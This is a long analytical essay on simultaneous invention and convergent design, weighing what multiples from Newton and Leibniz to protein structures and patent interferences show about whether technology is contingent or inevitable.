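# Simultaneous invention and convergent design as evidence about technological contingency

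## What multiple invention is supposed to show

Multiple invention, or simultaneous invention, occurs when two or more people independently arrive at the same device, method or discovery. The textbook example is calculus, the mathematics of continuously changing quantities, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out in the later seventeenth century. Their contemporaries mostly wanted to know which man had stolen the idea from the other. In 1712 the Royal Society of London published a report in Newton's favour, which Newton himself had written. Historians now accept that the two men developed calculus independently.

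Since neither man stole the idea from the other, the fact that both had it suggests that neither was necessary. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay drew that conclusion in an 1828 essay on the poet Dryden, reprinted in *Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*. He wrote that mathematics had advanced so far that somebody would have found the principle within a few years even if neither man had ever lived. He saw the same thing in the economics of his own day, where two unconnected writers had put forward the doctrine of rent almost at once. He was inclined to extend the point to every great addition to human knowledge, and thought that "we should have been Copernicans" even without Copernicus.

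A discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently is usually called a multiple. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) used the word in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* for something scholars had been noticing and listing for well over a century. A singleton is one that only one person or team ever makes. Merton considered singletons the odd cases. In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he supposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that look like singletons.

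Any claim that something would have happened anyway concerns a history that nobody can observe. Multiples are unusual evidence for such claims because they provide a real example of someone else making the same invention. Nobody can rerun the seventeenth century without Newton, but Leibniz developed the calculus too, which suggests that Newton was replaceable. It is doubtful whether this also shows that the calculus was bound to come or, by extension, that technology as a whole would have developed in much the same way whoever pursued it.

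### Five things that might have been otherwise

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would have been different had earlier events, people or institutions been different. Kinzel's *State of the field*, a survey of the parallel argument about science, reports a useful distinction drawn by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem. A contingent process is sensitive to its starting conditions, so similar beginnings can lead to quite different outcomes, while an inevitable process reaches the same outcome from many beginnings.

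Kinzel also takes up a distinction that John Beatty drew in writing about evolutionary theory. An outcome may be contingent because the process is partly random and could turn out differently even from an identical start. It may also be contingent without any randomness, because it depends on some earlier circumstance that could have been different. Comparing two inventors who worked in the same years with the same books is a fair way to test for randomness and for the importance of the particular person. It is much less useful for testing dependence on circumstances, because the two inventors shared most of theirs.

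One also has to say what is contingent. Joseph Martin argued in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) that the word covers distinct concepts, which differ in what they treat as contingent and on what. For inventions, there are five separate questions: who invents, when, whether anyone does at all, in what form, and for what use.

Who invents is the plainest of these. Newton or Leibniz would do, and a multiple answers the question almost by itself.

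Timing is a separate matter. If a second inventor finishes ten years after the first, without knowing of the first's work, then removing the first would have delayed the invention by about ten years, which can matter a good deal in a war or a patent race. Merton still allowed for genius. He argued that one great scientist does the work of a considerable array of lesser ones, so others would eventually make the same discoveries, but it would take a number of them.

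For an invention to appear, somebody has to notice it as well as make it. Merton called the old argument that all but one of the co-discoverers were superfluous "logically air-tight and sociologically false". People publish findings that nobody takes up, and the second or third announcement may be the first to get attention. A seemingly redundant inventor may therefore have been needed to get the invention noticed, even if someone else had already made it.

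Form is the shape an invention takes. Newton wrote dots over his letters, Leibniz wrote *dx* and *dy*, and most students today write as Leibniz did. Use is what people do with the invention. The physics that heats a reactor also drives a bomb, and countries have chosen differently between the two. Someone can think the calculus was inevitable and its notation an accident. A good part of the quarrel between determinists and constructivists arises because one side is talking about whether something would be invented at all, while the other is talking about its form.

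### Determinists and constructivists

*Technological Determinism*, a university reference page from Middlebury, distinguishes two claims that go by that name. The first is that technology follows its own path beyond the reach of culture or politics, and the second is that technology shapes society. Multiple invention is evidence only about the first. In this debate, a technological determinist is someone who holds that technology develops along a largely fixed path, whoever develops it. Critics use the label more than adherents do, usually to dismiss a position, so it helps to hear the view from people who hold it.

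Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, do hold this view. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to build AI agents capable of doing entire jobs, and their essay ends with a hiring notice, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Still, they set out the argument step by step. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and that people discover this tree of dependencies rather than design it. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step. As evidence, they cite simultaneous invention and the similarities between societies that had no contact with each other, and they infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Where a technology brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, anyone who abstains falls behind, so bans can only delay it. They conclude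 that people will end up with roughly the same technologies, in about the same order and manner, whatever they choose now.

"Roughly" is an important qualifier in that conclusion. Barnett and colleagues allow that regulation can slow a technology, that scribes wrote on papyrus in Egypt and on bamboo in China, and that the world has so far left human cloning alone, which they attribute to how long its benefits would take to arrive. They are firm that the major inventions will come and fairly firm about their order and broad form, but they leave open who will make them and exactly when. They also hold that AI which replaces workers will win out over AI which assists them. This is a claim about how a technology will be used, which multiple invention cannot support, and they argue for it from productivity instead.

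In his chapter *Convergence* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that if discoveries are inevitable, inventors are conduits for something that had to happen anyway, and we should expect them to be interchangeable.

Constructivism is the view that social groups and their negotiations, not technical merit alone, settle which design wins and what counts as working. Its founding paper, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984), set out to treat technology as sociologists had begun to treat science. Those sociologists had adopted a rule of symmetry, which requires explaining beliefs now thought true in the same way as beliefs now thought false. For example, some physicists reported a radiation called N-rays, which turned out not to exist. Under the rule, a sociologist may not explain belief in N-rays by vanity and ambition but belief in X-rays by the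 fact that X-rays exist. Applied to machines, the rule means that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design won, because the judgement that it worked is part of what needs explaining.

One of the two constructivist ideas that matter most here is interpretative flexibility, which means that different groups interpret the same artefact differently. Klein and Kleinman go further in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describing groups that see quite different objects, each group with its own definition of a working technology. For example, a racer might consider a fast, loud, wet early motorboat a good boat while an angler considers it a failure, and no measurement of the hull would settle the disagreement.

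The other idea is closure, which happens when the dispute about a design ends and the design becomes fixed. According to Klein and Kleinman, the groups negotiate over the design until all of them accept that it works for them, and development stops there, whether or not it works in some objective sense. Pinch and Bijker illustrated both ideas with the history of the bicycle.

A constructivist can accept many of the determinist's pairs of inventions and still draw a different conclusion. Two inventors who belong to the same groups and share an idea of success will naturally produce similar things. Some of the similarity may also result from closure, because once everyone agrees on what a telephone is, earlier and rather different devices start to look like telephones.

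Constructivists also have trouble with evidence. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, the philosopher Ian Hacking called the obvious retort "put up or shut up", meaning that anyone who says things could have gone another way should show the other way. Kinzel goes through the possible answers. The usual one is to point to a rival that people abandoned early and argue that it could have become as good, but an opponent can always reply that they abandoned it for sound reasons. Constructivists can also refuse the demand by arguing that a real alternative would have needed a whole community and decades of work. That seems fair, but it means the historical record can't test their claim.

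Determinists and constructivists are closer than their names suggest, since both can treat an outcome as inevitable under certain conditions. Kinzel quotes the historian John Henry, who observed that if social concerns do dominate, a constructivist history makes the outcome look inevitable given those concerns. On the determinist side, the physicist Steven Weinberg thinks that physics will arrive at one final theory whatever culture it starts from, but he grants that a collapse of funding could end the search. Kinzel calls this conditional inevitability. The two camps still disagree about which conditions had to be in place and how easily they might have been missing.

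### What the inference takes for granted

Gregory Radick, a historian of science whom Kinzel discusses, treats convergence as an empirical test of inevitability. The more separate paths led to a conclusion, and the more independent they were, the more plausible it is that the conclusion was inevitable. The test is reasonable, but a pair like Newton and Leibniz passes it only if four conditions hold.

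The inventors must have been independent, meaning that one inventor's success did not depend on knowledge of another's. Newton and Leibniz exchanged information about their methods in the 1670s, which helped sustain the accusation of theft. Independence can also fail when an inventor merely hears that a rival has succeeded, because that shows the problem is soluble, which may be the hardest thing to find out. Radick's own example is the rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900 by three botanists, all of whom, he points out, had been aware of Mendel's work at an earlier stage of their research.

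The inventions must also have been the same, and whether they were depends on how finely one describes them. The same engine can be called "a jet engine" or, more finely, "an axial-flow turbojet", the kind whose compressor drives air straight along the shaft. Nearly any two machines for the same purpose count as one invention if the description is coarse enough, which makes history look fixed. With enough detail, no two inventions are the same, and history looks open. A determinist and a constructivist can therefore agree on all the facts about a pair of inventions and still draw opposite lessons from it.

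Kinzel also cites the philosopher Léna Soler, who notes that theories often change while people are trying to reconcile them, so the process may create an agreement that was not there at first.

The inference goes wrong if the known multiples are a biased sample. Merton saw that they might be, because historians usually know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. Suppose ten teams work on a problem, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of solving it within a decade. The chance that at least two succeed, producing a multiple, is about 62 per cent, but a team working alone would still have only a 20 per cent chance. An invention can therefore be made more than once and still depend heavily on how many people were funded to look for it. Merton drew the practical lesson that if a funder gives only one grant per problem to avoid wasteful duplication,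 the discovery may no longer be inevitable. Lists of multiples also leave out inventions made only once, and historians have no way to list the ones that nobody made.

The hardest condition to meet is that the inventors' shared background was not contingent. Newton and Leibniz both built on coordinate geometry, read Latin, and belonged to the same European world of learned correspondence. Leibniz would still have invented calculus without Newton, but neither would have done so without that background. Their case shows that neither man was necessary to the invention, but it leaves open whether the scientific culture that produced them had to exist.

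A determinist can reply that coordinate geometry was itself a multiple, the work of both René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat. But they were Frenchmen of the same generation, so the same doubt applies to them. Merton was aware of this. He read multiples as a sign that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces", which makes the individual matter less and the society matter more. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* asks whether modern science would have reached the same results if it had developed outside the Western world and been as successful, which no pair of seventeenth-century Europeans can tell us.

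The determinist may prefer a conditional claim, that the calculus was bound to come given European mathematics as it stood in the 1660s. That position is respectable, and probably the one Macaulay had in mind, but it risks becoming trivial if the conditions include too much. In Hacking's example, Ole Römer, a serious and hard-working investigator, put the speed of light at about 140,000 miles per second in the seventeenth century, while the modern value is about 186,000. To insist that Römer would have found the right figure with modern instruments and no mistakes is to claim only that people who do exactly what modern physicists did will get the same result, which Hacking thought close to a tautology.

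## Lists of multiple inventions and the determinist argument

In the early twentieth century, American anthropologists and sociologists built a general theory of culture from the claim that an invention is bound to come once people know enough. At first they argued more about heredity than technology. Followers of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, attributed the achievements of nations to the inborn ability of their members, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber set out to refute them in *The Superorganic* (1917).

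Kroeber accepted that some people are born more able than others, but he denied that this explains history, because any large population has about the same share of able people. Athens achieved far more in 450 BC than in 550 BC, and a century is too short for the Athenians' heredity to have changed much. He concluded that the difference must lie in what able people had to work with. He wrote that a hundred Aristotles among the cave-dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodding mediocrities in his own century.

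Multiples were Kroeber's evidence that the individual genius hardly matters. Charles Darwin had kept the idea of natural selection to himself for twenty years when the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace also arrived at it. Kroeber asked his readers to imagine that Wallace had drowned among the Malay islands and that Darwin had died before publishing. He thought it absurd that biology would then have stayed where it was, since others must have been close behind. He called the history of inventions "one endless chain of parallel instances" and listed examples including the telephone, oxygen, the planet Neptune and the production of aluminium. He also included the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in the same summer, which is an odd example because they were racing to a place everyone knew existed.

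Mendel published the laws of heredity in the 1860s, which is awkward for Kroeber's claim that they were discovered in 1900 because they could have been discovered only then. The claim makes sense only if "discovered" means that biologists were ready to use the result.

The anthropologist Edward Sapir replied to Kroeber the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*. He agreed that historians exaggerate the influence of individuals, but pointed out that Kroeber had shrewdly picked his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where determinism is easiest to defend. Sapir asked whether the law in New Orleans would be what it is without Napoleon. His objection does not refute Kroeber's examples, but it is a reason not to generalize from them to laws and institutions, including the ones that govern how people use an invention.

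### The list of 148

Kroeber had said that cases of simultaneous invention could fill a volume. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, drawing on histories of science and technology. Only thirteen entries come under practical mechanical inventions, among them the sewing machine, the reaper and the typewriter. Another group, on electricity, includes the telegraph and the telephone. Determinists still cite the list as evidence about technology, but it consists mostly of scientific discoveries, in astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics and biology.

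Ogburn and Thomas explained invention by two factors, mental ability and the state of the existing culture. Inherited ability varies within a population, but its distribution changes very slowly, so every generation has some people who are able enough to invent. The stock of knowledge, tools and materials changes much faster. In *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of Ogburn's theory, the psychologist Floyd Allport identified this difference in speed as the reason for thinking that culture follows its own course. Ogburn also rejected the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention, because he thought the existing culture mattered more. Parents had always wanted fewer of their babies to die, but they had still lacked the medicine to prevent it.

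Their favourite examples are inventions that combine existing ones. Once boats and steam engines exist, they argue, somebody will put the engine in the boat. Electric railways likewise combine railways with electric motors, and six people claimed to have invented them. Ogburn found the wheel much harder to explain, because people seem to have invented it in only one part of the world. He supposed that a fuller account of the culture would reveal what was missing elsewhere. It may, but this answer makes the theory very hard to refute, since one can always attribute a missing invention to some condition that nobody has listed yet.

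Colum Gilfillan, Ogburn's research associate, gave the individual inventor an even smaller role. His *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) set out almost forty "social principles of invention", as Norman Storer notes in his 1973 introduction to Merton's papers, and a companion volume traced the history of the ship. Gilfillan saw an invention as an accumulation of small improvements with no clear beginning, and he found no sign that any important one had needed a particular genius. By his averages, 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, and another 24 before practical use. He also stressed that quite different devices can meet the same need, which makes it more likely that someone will meet the need but less certain which device they will use.

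The anthropologist Leslie White took the determinist argument furthest, in *The Science of Culture* (1949). He described a genius as someone in whose nervous system an important synthesis of cultural elements happens to take place. He thought that if Newton had grown up in a society without advanced mathematics, he would have calculated the way his neighbours did. That is surely true, but it shows only that the right culture is necessary for an invention, and White's argument also requires it to be sufficient.

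### A fixed sequence of machines

At mid-century, writers on technology used multiples to support the larger claim that machines have to come in a particular order. The economist Robert Heilbroner made the best-known case in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that the steam mill follows the hand mill because it is the next stage in the technical conquest of nature, and that no society can reach nuclear power before mastering electricity.

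Heilbroner had three kinds of evidence. The first was simultaneous invention, which suggested to him that discovery advances along a frontier rather than at random, though he admitted that the notion of simultaneity is impressionistic. The second was the absence of leaps, since nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. The third was predictability. He thought many scientists would be willing to forecast technology's general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

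The absence of leaps is good evidence that some inventions have to come before others. It is much weaker evidence for a single path, because branching paths also have an order, and people who follow one branch never reach the others. A willingness to forecast inventions doesn't show that they are predictable, since the forecasts may be wrong. Ogburn and Thomas, who also believed in inevitability, held that nobody could know inventions in advance.

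Heilbroner applied his thesis only to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and he knew that societies differ in how much effort they put into this and the direction they take. He also distinguished inventing a machine from using it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but no steam mills followed. Heilbroner thought that technology dominated society mainly in one historical period, when capitalism had freed technical change and societies had few means of controlling it.

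The French social theorist Jacques Ellul is often cited for the stronger view that technology drives its own development. In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English in 1964), he used the word "technique" for efficient methods of every kind, including methods of administration. He argued that technique had become self-augmenting, growing with hardly any decisive human intervention, and he explained identical inventions in several countries by this self-augmentation. In his view, its progress was irreversible within a given civilisation, and it was geometric because each new technique can combine with many existing ones. Yet he thought people drive this growth, because almost everyone in a modern society believes in technique and tries to improve some small part of it. Ellul also thought that earlier societies had kept technique within limits, so his account gives little support to the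 idea that technology has always followed a course of its own.

Kelly revived the argument in 2010, conceding more clearly than many earlier determinists that an invention's general type is inevitable but its specific form is not. In his view, the electric light bulb was bound to be invented, but it did not have to be a coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb. He cites a history of Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs, whose designs differed in filament, wiring, voltage and base.

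The bulbs count as one invention because Kelly defines the type very broadly, as light from electricity in a glowing bulb. Later inventors on the list could also have heard of earlier ones. His wartime example is better, because secrecy kept most of the teams apart. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, three American and the others French, German and Soviet, had each worked out the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. They wrote it differently and stressed different terms. Four teams treated it as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of those went on to make a bomb. The teams were still only partly independent, because nuclear fission had been public knowledge since early 1939 and all six could start from it.

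### New combinations of existing parts

Ogburn and Thomas's steamboat example already contains the mechanism most determinists rely on. Inventors mostly combine things that exist. The telegraph, for example, combined existing batteries, coils and circuits with a code for sending messages. Ten known elements can make 45 pairs. An eleventh adds ten more, which become available at the same time to everyone who knows all eleven. If enough people are looking, two of them may well try the same pair.

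The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things that could come next, given what exists now, the adjacent possible. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their simplest model starts with a number of items, M. A single item can give rise to a modified version of itself at a rate of P × α per unit of time, a pair can give rise to a combination at a rate of P × α², a group of three at P × α³, and so on. Here α is a small number that makes larger combinations rarer, and P is an overall rate of success. Adding up all the possible groups gives the expected number of new items per unit of time:

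P × [(1 + α)^M − 1]

One worked example starts with ten items, α = 0.01 and P = 1. The ten single items contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the 45 pairs contribute 45 × 0.0001 = 0.0045, so a new item appears about once every ten units of time. With 100 items the formula gives about 1.7 new items per unit, and with 500 it gives about 144, most of them from groups of three or more. On average the count reaches infinity after about 242 units, which mathematicians call an explosion. The climb from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units, and the rest takes only 47. The curve has the same hockey-stick shape as the usual graph of economic growth, which is nearly flat for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

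This is a reasonable sketch of why invention speeds up, but it gives determinism incomplete support because the formula describes how many items there will be, not which ones. Two runs of the model would produce similar curves but could produce quite different items. The model also doesn't predict multiples. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so two inventors choosing at random would hardly ever pick the same combination. To explain why Bell and Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, one has to add that only a few combinations are worth making and that many people can see which ones. That may often be true, but it needs its own evidence. Steel and colleagues themselves write that what exists now enables the next thing without necessarily causing it. In the version of their model where items can also be lost, the number of items sometimes falls to zero instead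 of growing explosively.

In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Roger Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues used a closely related equation to argue that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable. The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls this curve-fitting, because the equation yields a hockey-stick curve only when P and the α values are held fixed for the whole of history, at levels he considers unrealistic. Diamond thinks these values would change with the rule of law, patents, funding, access to science and the treatment of inventors. Bad enough institutions could push them to zero, and the curve would then never turn sharply upward. He notes that Koppl and colleagues themselves grant that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China, and adds that the equation cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution happened first in England.

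This seems right as a criticism of using the model as history. If the success rate depends on institutions, the explosion is inevitable only given those institutions, and the problem of shared background returns. Diamond is less convincing when he turns to people. He tells stories of inventors and entrepreneurs, including Wilbur Wright and Josiah Wedgwood, to show that courage and perseverance matter. They surely do, but one determined man's story cannot show that everyone else would have failed. Ogburn and Thomas had already listed Samuel Langley as a rival claimant to the flying machine.

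### Discoveries made only once

Merton dealt with the discoveries missing from the lists. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) he reported on 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber had studied, which later researchers tested against models of chance. He also stated the conditions for discovery more exactly than Ogburn and Thomas had. Besides the necessary knowledge and tools, he required that an appreciable number of investigators be attending to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because the science has reached that point. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, his example of a social need was finding a ship's longitude at sea, which drew seventeenth-century scientists towards astronomy.

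One objection to the determinist argument is that many discoveries have only one discoverer. Merton answered that these are multiples that publication cut short. Once a result is published, everyone else working towards it stops, and nobody records what they would have found.

Merton had several kinds of evidence for this. Some scientists admit to giving up work because others had already made the discovery or were about to. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled that he started on a set of questions and dropped it when he saw several authors following the same line. Scientists also behave as if they expect rivals. They used to deposit sealed and dated notes with academies to protect their priority, and Merton complained of a constant flow of premature papers written to establish it. Kelly has noticed the same hurry among inventors, who rush to the patent office as if someone else were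 about to file. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished at his death, and other people later made them independently.

Merton even thought the history of his own hypothesis confirmed it. He lists Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Galton, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among those who had come upon it. Some of the later ones could easily have read the earlier ones, though, so this is not especially strong evidence.

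The evidence varies in quality. Hadamard's rivals were pursuing the same line of research, but nobody knows whether they would have reached the same result. Inventors' hurry is evidence that they fear being beaten, but that fear can be sensible even when a rival is unlikely. If the first to file gets the whole patent and the second gets nothing, a one-in-ten chance of being beaten is reason enough to hurry. Cavendish's papers are much stronger evidence, because the later discoverers could not have learned from work they had never seen. But historians go through the notebooks of famous scientists and hardly anyone else's, and they are well placed to recognise a result only if somebody has found it again since, so they could easily miss a discovery that nobody repeated.

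The claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples can hardly be tested as it stands. A singleton counts as a multiple that publication prevented, and if nobody else was working on the problem, one can say that somebody would have taken it up later, without saying how much later. The claim becomes testable if it comes with a time limit and is applied to cases where news of the first success could not have stopped the others, because it was suppressed, kept secret or ignored. With a limit of a few years, the claim would hold for the wartime physicists. For Mendel's laws it would hold with a limit of forty years but not twenty, and even then the rediscovery may not have been fully independent.

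### What the lists leave uncounted

Lists of multiple inventions are good evidence that people sometimes invent the same thing independently. Historians dispute many of the entries, but even if half of Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases were mistakes, 74 would remain, far too many for independent invention to be a fluke.

A list of multiples can't show how often multiple invention happens, because it leaves out the total number of discoveries. If there were 300 comparable discoveries in the same period, 148 multiples would be about half of them, but if there were 15,000, they would be about 1 per cent. Ogburn thought that a list of singletons would mean little, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again. He had a point, since someone else might have come up with any given singleton if its inventor had not, but calculating the rate of multiples still requires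 some count of singletons.

Surveys of scientists come a little closer. Kelly reports that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic researchers in 1974 whether others had ever anticipated their work. Some 46 per cent said this had happened once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more. Jerry Gaston found similar rates among 203 British high-energy physicists, of whom 38 per cent reported one such experience and 26 per cent more than one. But these are shares of scientists, not of discoveries. A researcher who was anticipated on only one of forty papers still counts towards Hagstrom's 46 per cent.

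## How often inventions are made more than once

In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price realised that one could estimate how many possible discoveries nobody had made by using only the discoveries made more than once. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of the thousand apples on a tree. Some men will grab the same apple, and on average about 368 apples will stay on the tree. As the number of men per apple rises, so does the ratio of apples grabbed by three men to apples grabbed by two. Knowing how many apples are in each of these groups is therefore enough to estimate how many nobody touched.

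### Discovery as a matter of chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, explains multiples in much the same way. He thinks inventors combine ideas without knowing which combinations will work, so most attempts fail and success is partly luck. If many people try independently, each with a small chance of success, the number who succeed should follow the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for rare events. A standard example is the number of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks each year.

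The distribution depends on a single number, μ, which here is the average number of times that people make each possible discovery. The share of discoveries that people make exactly k times is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. For k = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−μ), which is the share that everyone misses. Dividing the formula for triplets (three discoverers) by the formula for doublets (two) leaves μ/3, so the ratio of triplets to doublets is enough to find μ.

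Merton's 264 multiples consist of 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 larger groups. If the number of times each possible discovery is made follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. That ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody made is e^(−μ), so if the model is right, people missed about 43 per cent of the discoveries they could have made.

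| Number of discoverers | Poisson model, μ = 0.85 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | unknown |
| One | 419 | not counted |
| Two | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 |
| Four | 11 | 17 |
| Five or more | 2 | 17 |

This counts against the view that inventions are inevitable. For people to miss only 1 per cent of possible discoveries, μ would have to be about 4.6. Quadruplets would then be more common than doublets or triplets, but Merton's list shows a very different pattern. Simonton adds that singletons outnumber all multiples combined. He concludes that the figures send any deterministic explanation "immediately into the trashcan".

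The model also supports Merton's warning against cutting duplicate research. If doubling the number of researchers doubled μ to 1.7, the share of missed discoveries would fall from 43 to 18 per cent.

Simonton's conclusion is still too strong, because inventors hear about each other's work. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model in which each success makes another less likely, since rivals who hear about it stop work. Some of Simonton's own figures fit this model well. The average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth, and large groups of duplicates became rarer. We would expect both changes if faster communication stopped later attempts.

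If people stop working on a problem when they hear it has been solved, an almost inevitable discovery can look like a lucky one. Suppose people solve a problem at an average rate of 0.57 times a year, but everyone hears of the first solution after twelve months and stops. The first solver will have no rivals about 57 per cent of the time, one rival 32 per cent of the time, and two rivals 9 per cent of the time. The ratio of triplets to doublets is then the same as in Merton's list, yet the chance that nobody solves the problem within twenty years is only about one in 90,000. Merton's counts alone therefore can't show whether 43 per cent of discoveries were missed or almost none. In simulations, too, several versions of the chance model produce the same distribution of multiples but give different estimates of how many discoveries everyone missed.

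The time between discoveries is more useful here than the number of them. Simonton reports that in about a fifth of multiples, the independent discoveries came within a year of each other, but in more than a third they came a decade or more apart. In the slow cases, news of the first discovery evidently didn't stop the later discoverers. If those problems had been likely to be solved every couple of years, the second solution should have come much sooner.

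### Long tails in the citation record

The bottom rows of the table show that the Poisson model also underestimates the number of large groups. It predicts 13 groups of four or more, but Merton found 34. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports the same excess in three larger collections: 1,434 multiples that Simonton gathered over a decade, 880 from records of protein structures, and 624 from a database of some 40 million journal articles. All four distributions have a long tail, meaning that most groups are small but large ones are much more common than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues therefore reject the model, but they still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

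Their conclusion doesn't follow from the long tail. A simple explanation for the tail is that many people look for a few of the possible discoveries and hardly anyone looks for the rest, so a single average μ describes none of them very well. This is a reason to expect the widely sought discoveries to be made, but it makes the others less certain.

One may also doubt whether the discoveries that Li and colleagues group together are the same. They rely on the disruption index, a measure of how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper itself (N_i), those that cite both the paper and its references (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The score is

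D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

If the three groups contain 80, 20 and 100 papers, D is 0.3. D ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for most papers. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and looked for "siblings", meaning papers with the same most-cited reference. For example, Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's papers of 1936 and 1937 both built on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal mathematics and, on this measure, displaced it.

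Li and colleagues report that a disruptive paper and the work it displaces share a field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs, and use this to argue that the two address the same problem. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so almost any paper would share a field with the work it cites more often than a random pair would. Their scheme also has only 292 fields, one of which covers all of molecular biology, so two papers in the same field can build on the same famous paper and report quite different discoveries.

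Church and Turing did reach equivalent results. Li and colleagues' other case is the structure of DNA, where they treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as an independent alternative to James Watson and Francis Crick's. This is a poor example of independence, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before publishing.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can also hide real simultaneous discoveries. Suppose two papers announce the same breakthrough and later authors always cite them together. If neither paper cites the other, and nobody cites the older work any more, both score 1. But if the second paper cites the first even once, every later author cites the second paper along with one of its references, and the second paper's score drops to −1. Careful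 scientists cite their rivals, so the index could easily miss the cases that Li and colleagues are looking for.

Kim and colleagues propose a different measure, based on a technique for analysing language. An algorithm follows chains of citations through a database of over 55 million papers and gives each paper two positions in an abstract space, one reflecting the earlier work it draws on and the other reflecting the later work that draws on it. A large distance between the two indicates a disruptive paper, while two papers whose "later work" positions nearly coincide may be twins. The measure was better than the disruption index at picking out Nobel Prize-winning papers. The ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs.

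The method finds papers that later scientists use in the same way, so it also counts a discovery as simultaneous when one team spreads it over two papers. Someone still has to check whether different people wrote the papers and what each knew of the other. The method may eventually become a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't yet provide a rate of simultaneous discovery.

### Rates from surveys, proteins and patents

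In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathers several studies that start from discoveries in general rather than from those known to have been made more than once. Most find that duplication is uncommon.

In 1966, Hagstrom surveyed American scientists about their current projects, and only 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their work. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through, and so estimates the risk at about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. This figure approximates the share of discoveries that are anticipated, unlike the figure of roughly 62 per cent, which is the share of scientists who had been anticipated at some point.

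The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank to measure how often separate teams determine the shape of the same protein. Biologists usually have to deposit a protein's three-dimensional shape there before they publish it, and the deposit stays confidential until publication. The records therefore show when two teams completed the same work without having seen each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The study covers nearly all of its field, but it counts closely related proteins as the same discovery. A protein's shape is also an unusually well-defined target, because everyone in the field knows that the shape exists and roughly how to find it. There was no such shared knowledge about the telephone in 1870.

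Deryc Painter and colleagues looked at technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Later papers also used 3,488 of these terms, of which 197 (5.6 per cent) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible.

Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, or about one for every 2,700 papers in the database. The true rate must be higher, because a pair can qualify only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of enough citing papers is available. Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that some pairs are more alike than others. He also explains that the method works because science lets several teams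 share the credit for a discovery, whereas the institutions that govern inventions do not.

Patents provide the most direct evidence about technology, and the lowest rate of repeated invention. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to file. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. There were 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent even if every case was a genuine double invention.

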